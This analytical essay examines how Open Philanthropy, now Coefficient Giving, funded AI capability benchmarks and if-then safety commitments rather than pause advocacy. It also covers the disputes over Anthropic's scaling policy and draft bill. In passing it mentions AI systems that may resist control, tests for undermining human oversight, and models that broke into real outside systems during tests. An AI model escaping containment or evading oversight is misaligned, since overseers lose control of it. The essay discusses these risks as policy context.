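Philanthropists spent years funding work on AI tests, which is partly why governments could call on experienced evaluators by 2026. Open Philanthropy was one of the biggest donors in the field. Its grants can look like Karnofsky's argument put into practice, funding the tests that if-then commitments need but not campaigns to pause AI.

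That account combines three claims: that Open Philanthropy funded evaluations and standards, that it did so because of Karnofsky's view, and that it declined to fund pause advocacy for the same reason. The grants for evaluations are well documented, and there is some direct evidence about the motive, but the evidence for the claim about pause advocacy is only a correlation.

### Grants for tests and standards

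On 10 November 2023, two weeks after Karnofsky's post on pausing, Open Philanthropy opened two calls for proposals. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the programme, announced them in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023). One was for benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, that measure what AI agents can do. The other was for research on how language models would affect the world over the next few years, such as expert forecasts and controlled trials of whether the models make workers more productive.

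The benchmark call offered $300,000 to $3 million per project. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks from real professions, with the hardest taking an expert a few hours or more, and scores that would rise gradually as agents improved. It named the ASL-3 tests in Anthropic's RSP as an example of work it would fund. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, reports that the benchmark call closed in July 2024 after $25 million in grants and that the other call closed in May 2024 after $2 million.

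Open Philanthropy gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark. It also supported Cybench, a set of hacking tasks from Stanford University, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The British and American governments' AI safety institutes used both of these benchmarks when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

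Another call followed in early 2025, under the heading *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*. It sought harder tests, on which a high score would be strong evidence of danger. It also sought research on how to interpret results and secure ways for outsiders to examine models. Separate calls covered technical safety research and AI governance. The governance call, which closed in January 2026, listed "if-then commitments" among the company policies that applicants could develop, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*.

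Grants for standards were smaller. Open Philanthropy's *AI Standards Lab* records $200,000 for work on AI standards and risk management. Open Philanthropy also lists $2.5 million for GovAI and $1,866,559 for the Center for AI Safety, but those grants were for general support.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives yearly totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building. Readers can compare these totals with the two 2023 calls and with the grants listed in Epoch AI's *Support us*, since Epoch measures AI progress.

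| Year | Total for AI safety, security and field-building | Identified grants for tests and measurement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | Up to $27 million, from the two 2023 calls | Up to 16% |
| 2025 | $351 million | At least $8.6 million, to Epoch AI | At least 2.4% |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | At least $26.1 million, to Epoch AI | Roughly 2.6% or more |

The shares are rough. Open Philanthropy may have made some grants from the 2023 calls before the end of that year, the totals may leave out policy work, and the later figures omit everything funded under the 2025 call on evaluations.

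Other kinds of work received much more. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, its largest AI safety grant ever. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may resist it, received $36 million in November 2025 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Even if Karnofsky's view explained every grant for tests, it would explain only part of what Coefficient Giving funded.

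### METR's funders

METR's published list of supporters includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving, although METR would be an obvious grantee because the RSP framework came from it. The list names the Audacious Project, which provided METR's first large institutional funding, as well as several foundations, individual donors and the British government's AI Security Institute. It ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out a grant, but it isn't evidence of one.

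Open Philanthropy had indirect links to METR. It funded the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR was still a team there. Cotra excluded that team from the 2023 calls because she was married to Paul Christiano, who ran the Center. But the benchmark call cited METR's tasks as an example, and Open Philanthropy expected most projects that used METR's technical format to be eligible, so it was willing to fund others to build the kind of tests METR had pioneered. According to METR's biography of Karnofsky, he was an unpaid adviser to METR while he was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy. Cotra has since joined METR's staff.

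### Karnofsky's influence on the grants

Karnofsky shaped Open Philanthropy's interest in AI. When Karnofsky left in 2024, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna would have given very differently without him, particularly in areas like AI that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned. As late as January 2023, Karnofsky announced in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* how good a grant aimed at the long-term future had to be.

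Karnofsky's part in the November 2023 calls is less clear. In April 2024, he wrote that he had overseen grantmaking but that his work "no longer involves significant involvement in grantmaking". He had spent about a year on early warning signs of dangerous AI and on commitments to respond to them, and the calls opened during that year. By then Alexander Berger was chief executive and Cotra was running the programme. Karnofsky may well have discussed the programme with Cotra, but the published accounts do not show that he chose its subject or approved its grants.

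Cotra's explanation is better evidence of the motive. Before the launch, she told people working on AI risk in an email that better measurement could convince people that powerful AI might arrive soon, if that was true, and could help with "enabling a regime of precautions gated to capabilities". She published the email in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (2023). Precautions tied to capabilities are the central idea of an if-then commitment, so the idea helped motivate the programme.

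But she may not have got it from Karnofsky. She drafted the project in late July and early August 2023, before Anthropic published its RSP, and modeled it on the work of the team that became METR. Her husband had also contributed much of the thinking behind RSPs.

The link is explicit in the 2025 call, which Catherine Brewer drafted with Alex Lawsen after Karnofsky had left. They wrote that if-then commitments depend on accurate tests and are compatible with many different beliefs about AI progress. The second point is close to Karnofsky's argument about coalitions. They credited his paper on tripwires as a source for their list of dangerous capabilities.

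Open Philanthropy's priorities only partly matched Holden Karnofsky's. Two of his six tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons, which Open Philanthropy left off its list of capabilities to test. The list covered AI research, cyberattacks, mastering unfamiliar hostile environments and undermining human oversight. Applicants who wanted to test for anything else had to explain how the capability could lead to a catastrophe.

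The calls rely on the usefulness of conditional commitments and do not discuss whether a pause is achievable, so none of this shows that Open Philanthropy funded tests as a substitute for a pause.

A pause would also need tests. Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* describes an ideal pause that would end only when scientists can quickly detect early signs of danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Cotra that he would much rather see work on hard limits now, but he could imagine tests helping people set and enforce those limits. So a funder that wanted a pause might have made many of the same grants.

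### Other reasons to pay for tests

The main reason Open Philanthropy gave in its public call for benchmarks was to settle a scientific disagreement. Some experts expected AI agents to outperform professionals at almost every task within five to twenty years, and others expected modest effects. Existing benchmarks could not show who was right. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, worried and sceptical participants made similar predictions about benchmark scores but still disagreed about the risk. Open Philanthropy hoped that harder, more realistic tasks would change some minds.

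This fits the history of Open Philanthropy's staff. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), former researcher Joe Carlsmith describes a team that began around 2019 to investigate whether AI would come soon, advance fast, have large effects and be dangerous. Cotra wrote one of the team's main reports on when powerful AI might arrive. People who had spent years making such forecasts had good reason to want better data, whether or not any company adopted an RSP.

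A funder can also check whether researchers finished a benchmark and whether governments use it, but will find it much harder to tell whether a campaign changed public opinion. Coefficient Giving presents Cybench and LAB-Bench as successes because national institutes adopted them.

Political caution may also have mattered. A benchmark is less likely than a campaign to embarrass a donor, and Open Philanthropy depended heavily on one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Good Ventures therefore still supplied about four fifths of the money. The foundation's caution is documented for some political grants, but there is no direct evidence that it led the staff to choose benchmarks.

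### Funding for pause advocacy

Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. The article includes a statement from Coefficient Giving about working with more donors, but no reply to Elmore's accusation.

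The Future of Life Institute did fund the group, awarding it $200,000 to raise public awareness and involve communities, according to *PauseAI US* (2026). The grant shows that at least one donor concerned about AI considered the work worth funding, but it doesn't explain why Coefficient Giving did not.

Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals listed six subjects, including international governance and company policy but not pause campaigns. This is consistent with Elmore's complaint. However, the call did not list pause advocacy as ineligible, and it allowed exceptional proposals on other subjects. Coefficient Giving had also supported the Center for AI Safety, whose work it described as including advocacy.

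Karnofsky's stated view does not justify refusing a grant for pause advocacy. He wrote that someone should be trying it because people could learn a lot from the attempt, including whether the public could be mobilised and what partial victories were likely. A funder that agreed could have paid for a small campaign as an experiment. One reader urged him at the time to use his influence over Open Philanthropy's grants. He had stated at the top of the post that his views were his own, not Open Philanthropy's.

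The views of Luke Muehlhauser, who has long worked on the organisation's AI governance grants, may explain more. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should make their case loudly and repeatedly, because the greatest barrier to action was a lack of political will. But he thought most concrete progress, including company RSPs, came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. A grantmaker with this view might give public campaigns low priority without opposing a pause. However, Muehlhauser was speaking for himself, not explaining a decision about PauseAI US.

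Donors' preferences do rule out some grants. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and said his team recommended such work to other donors instead. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* adds that foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns, and that many think tanks outside the United States do not want to appear influenced by an American organisation. None of these restrictions is specifically about pausing.

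Staff at Coefficient Giving also describe practical constraints. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they say they had to close the governance call so that staff could look for people to fill important gaps. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, they say most useful activities attract no promising applications. A lack of applicants doesn't explain well why an existing group that wants money would go unfunded. A lack of staff explains it better, but the organisation still had to decide which work deserved its staff's time.

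Open Philanthropy's decisions matter because it provides a large share of the money for AI safety. In 2025 it estimated that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, of which its $168 million was 22–37%. It acknowledged that this concentration left blind spots and asked other donors to make different bets.

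Coefficient Giving says it turns down many good proposals, so a refusal alone reveals little about its reasons. Its staff may have thought a pause was unachievable, doubted this particular group, worried about their main donor's reputation, or wanted to protect Anthropic. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, though an internal assessment of an actual application might.

### Whether better tests speed up AI

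People who want AI to slow down can object to funding benchmarks because a benchmark can reveal profitable uses of AI and attract investment, and it lets researchers compare designs and improve them faster. Cotra wrote in her email that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, but that the benefits outweighed this harm.

She wanted to avoid the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic of many people who could take a risky step goes ahead, even though most of the others think it harmful. She therefore asked 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for years whether running the calls would be good or bad overall, ignoring what else she could do with her time. Of the thirty who replied, eleven answered "positive", fourteen answered "lean positive", one answered "lean negative" and four had no idea. Their first reactions were more mixed, as sixteen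 liked the idea and eleven felt torn.

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would have been in favour and 18 against. The result is therefore a fairly reliable measure of opinion within the group. But she chose its members herself, though she tried to include several schools of thought. Those who agreed to be named included her husband, two of her colleagues (Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel), and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. People who accept the general strategy of testing models may also share the mistakes behind it.

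In the written answers, Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but said it depended on how much research on advanced agents the money would pay for. He thought a $5 million training run would be bad, but projects under about $1 million were probably good. Soares had no idea whether the calls would help. He feared that tests would create a false sense of security, and saw no workable plan for what to do once they revealed dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's later experience supports his concern about the lack of a plan, since governments did not act on the warnings from its tests.

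Habryka's concern also proved relevant. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* (July 2024), defun complained that at least two grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. One was Karthik Narasimhan, who led the Princeton project. Defun pointed out that his stated goal was to build intelligent agents that learn from experience.

Open Philanthropy had refused to fund projects whose main aim was to build better agents, but it accepted that some grantees might improve them while testing their benchmarks. Its 2025 call asked for private test sets, mainly to keep models from training on the answers, and for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into targets for developers. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to build benchmarks, so the grants probably added little to the pace of progress. This is a guess that the survey cannot confirm,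 because it measured what people expected rather than what happened.

### Ties to Anthropic

The other objection is that people close to Anthropic had a reason to prefer tests to a pause. Karnofsky's family ties to the company predate his job there. Mathews and Goldman report that he and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario while the couple were engaged. Carlsmith followed Karnofsky from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character.

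The evidence for a financial tie is weaker. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, Moskovitz invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds, and he and Tuna moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. Longterm Wiki is an aggregator, and its figures for the size of the investment are estimates, so the objection should not rest on it.

Future donations may matter more. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at about $37.8 billion in March 2026. Such donations are easier now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for new AI wealth. The technology news site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

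Berger told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he did not think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He has a point about the history, since Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI only in late 2020. A shared belief that AI was dangerous could have led to both the friendships and the grants. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy also warned that developers have incentives to play down their models' risks, and it offered to fund ways to check their claims.

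Cotra excluded her husband's organisation to limit conflicts of interest. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy partly for the same reason, although he had overseen grants there while married to Anthropic's president.

These ties could have had an effect even though Open Philanthropy funded tests. Tests cost Anthropic far less than a pause would, and Transformer expects that nonprofits whose evaluations feed into the RSP will likely be among those receiving donations from Anthropic employees. The conflict of interest is real, but there is no evidence that it decided any particular grant.

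Some evaluators have rules to protect their independence. METR cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, according to Transformer. If Anthropic's employees give through Coefficient Giving and Coefficient's staff choose the recipients, evaluators with rules like METR's will have to decide whether they can take the money.

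## The charge that conditional commitments delay stronger action

Elmore's complaint about Coefficient Giving is part of a wider charge that if-then commitments get in the way of the stronger measures many of their supporters say they want. People who make this charge may mean that companies adopt commitments to hold off regulation, that commitments make stricter rules less likely regardless of anyone's intent, or that talent and money went into commitments when they could have gone into a campaign for a pause.

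Each claim needs its own evidence. A company's lobbying can show its motive, but the motive doesn't establish the effect, because a company may try to stop a law and fail, or stop one unintentionally. The effect on legislation depends on what legislators would have done without the commitments, which nobody can observe. Whether the commitments drew effort and funding away from other work depends on what the same people and donors would otherwise have done.

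### What safety advocates told the public

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour made the angriest version of the charge in 2023. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed that all progress towards artificial general intelligence should stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. In public, they said, the same people promoted whatever they thought was feasible. Leahy and Alfour called this lying and gave RSPs as the newest example.

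Their argument is mainly about how RSPs affect support for a halt. When they asked investors and politicians to support one, they were told that most AI safety experts disagreed with them and that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. They accused Dario Amodei of using Anthropic's RSP to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. They also complained that the team that became METR presented RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. A politician who hears many experts praise RSPs and few call for a halt will reasonably conclude that few experts want one.

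Several readers rejected the word "lying". One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their real preference. Another doubted that most people at Open Philanthropy or in the companies' safety teams held the beliefs Leahy and Alfour attributed to them, and worried that people would treat real disagreement as dishonesty.

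A third reader thought the complaint was fairer when aimed at company leaders. When Sam Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, a senator quoted his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. After another witness objected that he had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The reader called this a lie of omission. The reader also said that Amodei had implied in a podcast that he put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%, but had not given the Senate that estimate.

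Leahy and Alfour wrote that it would be very easy to prove them wrong, because anyone who wanted a halt could say so in public. Karnofsky did so in *We're Not Ready*. Leahy and Alfour accused Paul Christiano of "the loudest silence", but that same month he wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary RSPs were no substitute for regulation. The charge of concealment therefore fits neither man. But both posts appeared on forums for people already interested in AI safety, and a minister at Bletchley Park was much more likely to hear Amodei's speech than to read them.

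### The word "responsible"

Pause campaigners also objected to the name "responsible scaling". One of them told a defender of RSPs that nobody could scale further responsibly, because doing so would subject the world to a 10–25% risk of extinction. Campaigners called the policies "safety-washing", meaning that the policies made a dangerous activity look safe.

Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, thought the phrase "responsible scaling" presumed the result of the safety tests before anyone had run them, because it implied that the company would scale whatever the tests found. He suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead. He also wanted each policy to open with a warning that the company had written it in the middle of a race, could not show that it was sufficient, and did not recommend it as public policy.

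Campos's main objection was that RSPs left out the basic steps of risk management. A company in a dangerous industry first sets a limit on acceptable risk, covering both likelihood and severity. It then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and changes the project until the risks are within the limit. American regulators, for example, require a nuclear reactor design to have a theoretical chance of core damage of at most 1 in 10,000 per year. RSPs skip to particular capabilities and the tests for them, without specifying how much risk is acceptable.

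He cited Anthropic's first RSP, which called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive in the outside world by itself. "Unlikely" could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. If an accident then happened, outsiders could not tell whether the company had been careless or unlucky.

Campos informally asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction, and got answers above 1% and as high as 5%. Anthropic has now offered models with ASL-3 protections for about 18 months, which is too short to test the estimates well. Even at 5% a year, the chance of avoiding extinction over that period would be about 93%.

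A defender of RSPs could reply that nuclear engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large AI model, so a precise figure for AI would be mostly guesswork. Campos accepted that AI was harder to understand, but wrote that in risk management, being unable to show that a risk is acceptable counts as a failure. Under his approach, Anthropic would have had to stop when it entered the grey zone.

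He also worried about escape clauses. He called METR's version the "white knight clause" because it lets a company proceed on the grounds that its rivals are worse, and he doubted that any company sees itself as the bad guy. Anthropic's current rules on delay depend on what its competitors do, which supports his criticism.

### Whether the halt would be short

Conditional pauses are usually worded so that a company stops "until" its safeguards are ready, which implies that someone will find the safeguards and that the halt will be fairly short. One defender of the Future of Life Institute's open letter objected that nobody may know how to make the next generation of models safe, and that it may not even be possible. The defender also pointed out that a company deciding for itself when to resume is under the same competitive pressure that made it reluctant to stop, and argued that developers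 should have to show an outside body that it is safe to continue.

Karnofsky accepted that even a company's conditional pause could be very long, and his ideal pause might last decades. But the companies may have found it easier to promise a pause because they expected delays to be short. Anthropic kept its promise while the missing safeguards took months to build, and dropped it when building them might have taken years.

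### Lines that people might have drawn in 2020

Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, proposed a way to check whether people keep moving the conditions for a pause. In *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, he asks readers to imagine a commitment written in 2020 that might have called for a pause if an AI system showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or had some ability to act as an agent. Dickens argues that models have since done all of these things or come close. He therefore wants companies to pause at least until AI safety researchers agree on which safeguards are needed and the companies have fully implemented them.

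People who follow AI closely get used to each new ability, and something that would have alarmed them a few years earlier becomes an ordinary product feature. A commitment written in advance is supposed to prevent this. But if a developer sets the threshold just beyond what current models can do and raises it as models improve, the commitment never takes effect.

Dickens chose the lines after he knew what had happened, which weakens the test. Someone writing in 2020 might have picked other warning signs that have still not appeared. Some of his lines would also have been bad tripwires. "Some degree of agentic capabilities" covers much useful software, and it does not meet Karnofsky's criterion that a capability could do very great damage without special safeguards. People who draw a line early know less, so they may put it in the wrong place, and moving it later may be an improvement.

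Anthropic removed its threshold for an entry-level AI researcher just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached it. Dickens would have predicted this, although the company had other reasons for changing its policy. His containment example has also become less hypothetical. In 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and none of their policies required a general halt in response.

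### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky raised the charge himself in *We're Not Ready*. He saw a risk that governments would treat RSPs as enough and either not regulate at all or copy the companies' policies into law instead of doing something more ambitious.

His answer depended on how much political support strict rules had. Where support was strong, he expected governments to treat the companies' policies as a minimum. Where it was weak, he thought an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be a major benefit, because nothing better was available. He therefore considered the risk relatively low. He also wanted supporters of RSPs to say openly that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules.

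He added that fighting an improvement because people might mistake it for a solution felt "icky", though he found it hard to say why. This would not have persuaded Campos, who doubted that RSPs were an improvement. If they give legislators false confidence, it is reasonable to oppose them.

Another defender of RSPs told Campos that he was worrying too much about locking in a bad framework, because governments would get repeated opportunities to pass better rules as AI became more important to the economy. The defender was right about the opportunities, as American legislators have debated major AI bills every year since.

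### What Anthropic asked Congress for

The most detailed evidence about motive is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in 2026 and *Politico* published on 16 October. In June the company had called for government power to block dangerous models. Its draft included that power but made it hard to use. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

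The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Outside evaluators would certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model.

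The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and kept state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim found Anthropic's draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July, but better on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

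Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language at policymakers' request and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that circulating a bill shows what a company is asking for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Cimino conceded the language overriding state laws was not precise enough and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

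The draft shows that Anthropic's lobbying can be much weaker than its public statements. But Hashim and Mowshowitz suggest a motive other than avoiding regulation. The Trump administration had already targeted Anthropic, and the company may have feared giving officials a power they could use against it. That fear is self-interested, but a safety advocate could share it.

Amodei answered Calvin in a reply that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He wrote that Anthropic had played a key role in California's SB 53 when supporting regulation was politically dangerous for the company, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He also listed other decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and the delay of Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations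 forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

Anthropic supported SB 53, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. The draft bill suggests that Anthropic prefers rules that limit the government's discretion as well as its own. Neither fact shows why it adopted an RSP in 2023. The claim that companies adopted RSPs to avoid regulation would need evidence of a company citing its RSP as a reason not to pass a law, and the draft bill's critics did not accuse Anthropic of that. There is less evidence about other companies, whose motives may have been different.

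### Whether stricter rules became less likely

Karnofsky predicted that, if political support was weak, RSPs would have the advantage of making conditional pauses part of the industry standard. That prediction has not held up well, because the pauses, which he had considered the most valuable part of RSPs, have largely disappeared. The American state laws adopted the companies' frameworks without requiring a halt, and Anthropic then removed most of its own promise to stop.

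Turning company policies into law may have weakened them. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to supplement its RSP with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends this as necessary for flexibility. One would also expect a cautious company to do this once the law can punish it for breaking its own rules.

Political support grew in 2026, and some legislators treated the existing rules as a minimum, as Karnofsky had expected. Hashim writes that stronger state laws were imminent by October. But a federal law could turn that minimum into a maximum by overriding stricter state rules, as Anthropic's draft would have done. Karnofsky's reply did not consider this. Hashim feared that the draft would use up a rare opportunity and leave Congress as the only route to stronger rules.

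The White House accord of September 2026 is the clearest case of officials accepting promises in place of law. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as settling the matter. The accord is evidence that voluntary promises can reduce the pressure for a law, but because it is not an if-then commitment, it is only indirect evidence that RSPs did so.

Other causes could explain most of the delay. Trump and the governors of California and New York might well have resisted strict rules even if no company had ever published an RSP. Pause campaigners can answer that the governors would have faced more pressure if prominent experts had demanded a halt since 2023. This is possible, but it is hard to judge without knowing how much influence those experts' support would have had, and we cannot observe 2023–2026 without RSPs.

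The defender who argued with the pause campaigner in 2023 also said that if powerful AI was coming very soon, governments would have to put well-enforced RSPs into law within a few years, before two more generations of scaling. Three years later, no American law requires a developer to stop scaling when its safeguards are inadequate. This counts against RSPs as a fast route to regulation, but it does not show that they blocked a faster one, since the pause campaign has not produced such a law either.

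### What the same effort could have done

In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens argues that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research, and says he wants his donations to make a global ban more likely. His argument supports moving money to advocacy, mainly from technical research. Identified grants for tests and measurement were a small share of Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending, so redirecting all of them to pause campaigns would have left most of the field's budget unchanged.

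The loss of talent could matter more. A handful of well-known people developed and defended RSPs, and their public support might have helped a pause campaign more than a grant would have. But Christiano and Hubinger had doubts about such a campaign and probably would not have joined it. Karnofsky is the critics' best example, because he wanted a pause but chose to spend his time on something else.

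An example with invented numbers shows how the claims about effect and opportunity cost combine. Suppose a pause campaign has a 5% chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, an expected reduction of 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. Suppose commitments have a 40% chance of reducing the risk by 2 points, an expected reduction of 0.8 points. Someone who could support only one should choose the campaign.

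If it is possible to pursue both, the answer depends on how much they interfere. Let *c* be the share of the campaign's chance of success that commitments destroy. The two together are worth

(1 − *c*) × 1.0 + 0.8

points, which is more than the campaign alone as long as *c* is below 80%. If commitments reduce the risk by only half a point, they are worth 0.2, and the limit falls to 20%. In general, the limit is the value of the commitments divided by the value of the campaign. Commitments may add nothing once a pause is in force, but allowing for that lowers the first limit only to about 79%.

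Both diverted effort and political harm count towards *c*. If commitments draw so many organisers and donors away from the campaign that its chance of success falls from 5% to 3%, that is a loss of 40%. If they also make politicians half as likely to agree to a pause, the chance falls to 1.5%, a total loss of 70%. Pursuing both commitments and the campaign would still be slightly better than the campaign alone in the first version of the example, but much worse in the second.

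The two sides would put different numbers into almost every line.

| Input | Value in the example | Critics | Karnofsky and other supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pause campaign succeeds | 5% | Higher, if experts openly call for a halt | Low, because people disagree about the risk |
| Reduction in risk if it succeeds | 20 points | Large | Large for a global pause, uncertain for a partial one |
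| Chance that commitments work | 40% | Low, because companies can rewrite them | Higher, because many people can accept them |
| Reduction in risk if they work | 2 points, or half a point | Close to zero, or negative if they create false confidence | Modest at first, larger if governments build on them |
| Share of the campaign's chance that commitments destroy | Worthwhile below 80%, or below 20% | Large | Small, or negative if commitments make a pause easier |

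They mostly agree that a global pause would greatly reduce the risk. The example can include Karnofsky's doubts about partial pauses. If the campaign also has a 15% chance of producing a badly designed pause that raises the risk by 2 points, its value falls from 1.0 to 0.7. Commitments would then be the better choice even if they ruined the campaign completely.

The last line of the table could also be negative. Christiano expected RSPs to make a pause more likely, and Karnofsky hoped they would get people used to the idea that some conditions justify one. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post suggested that calls for a pause could also help RSPs, since demands for a complete halt can make moderate proposals look more reasonable.

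Events since 2023 bear most directly on the value of commitments. Anthropic's classifiers and security improvements are real benefits, but a commitment that no longer requires a company to stop probably reduces risk less than one that does. That moves the calculation towards the critics' figures, so less interference with stronger action would outweigh the commitments' benefits.

### The protests and the coalition statement of November 2026

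The criticism became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They said the company used "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

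Leahy signed, as did Elmore and other leaders of the PauseAI groups. So did the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and several Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. There were more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026), the Center's newsletter.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause and accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) also accuses Anthropic of trying to consolidate power.

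The statement mainly supports the claim about motive, and the draft bill is the best evidence behind it. But the signatories do not all mean the same thing by self-serving regulation. Some want much stricter rules and think Anthropic asks for too little regulation. Others are open-source advocates or accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. This second group is more likely to fear rules that protect Anthropic from competition, and many in it probably think the company asks for too much regulation. Their agreement shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it does not show that the signatories think RSPs prevented a pause.

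The complaint about courting employees matters here because Anthropic's RSP may have drawn potential staff away from the pause campaign, if a reputation for safety attracts people who would otherwise work against the race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", joined the protest outside its San Francisco headquarters on 19 November. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. These cases show that some people changed their minds, but they don't show how many the company's safety policies had attracted.

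The signatories also give some reason to doubt that funding keeps critics quiet. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement. Another signatory was Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.

More than 100 people joined the San Francisco protest, and police arrested about four, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the same day. Protesters also gathered in New York. Some protesters wanted AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. That demand is unconditional, though it covers only one route to progress. The protests show that people were still campaigning publicly for a halt after three years of RSPs, but the crowd's size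 does not show how large the movement would have been without RSPs.

Eleven days later, Amodei announced the training delay and proposed the compulsory waiting period. Nolan presents the waiting period as a response to some of the critics' concerns. But the company had been moving staff into safety work for months, so the protests may have had little to do with the delay. If they did influence him, public pressure led him in November to announce a delay that Anthropic's RSP did not require.
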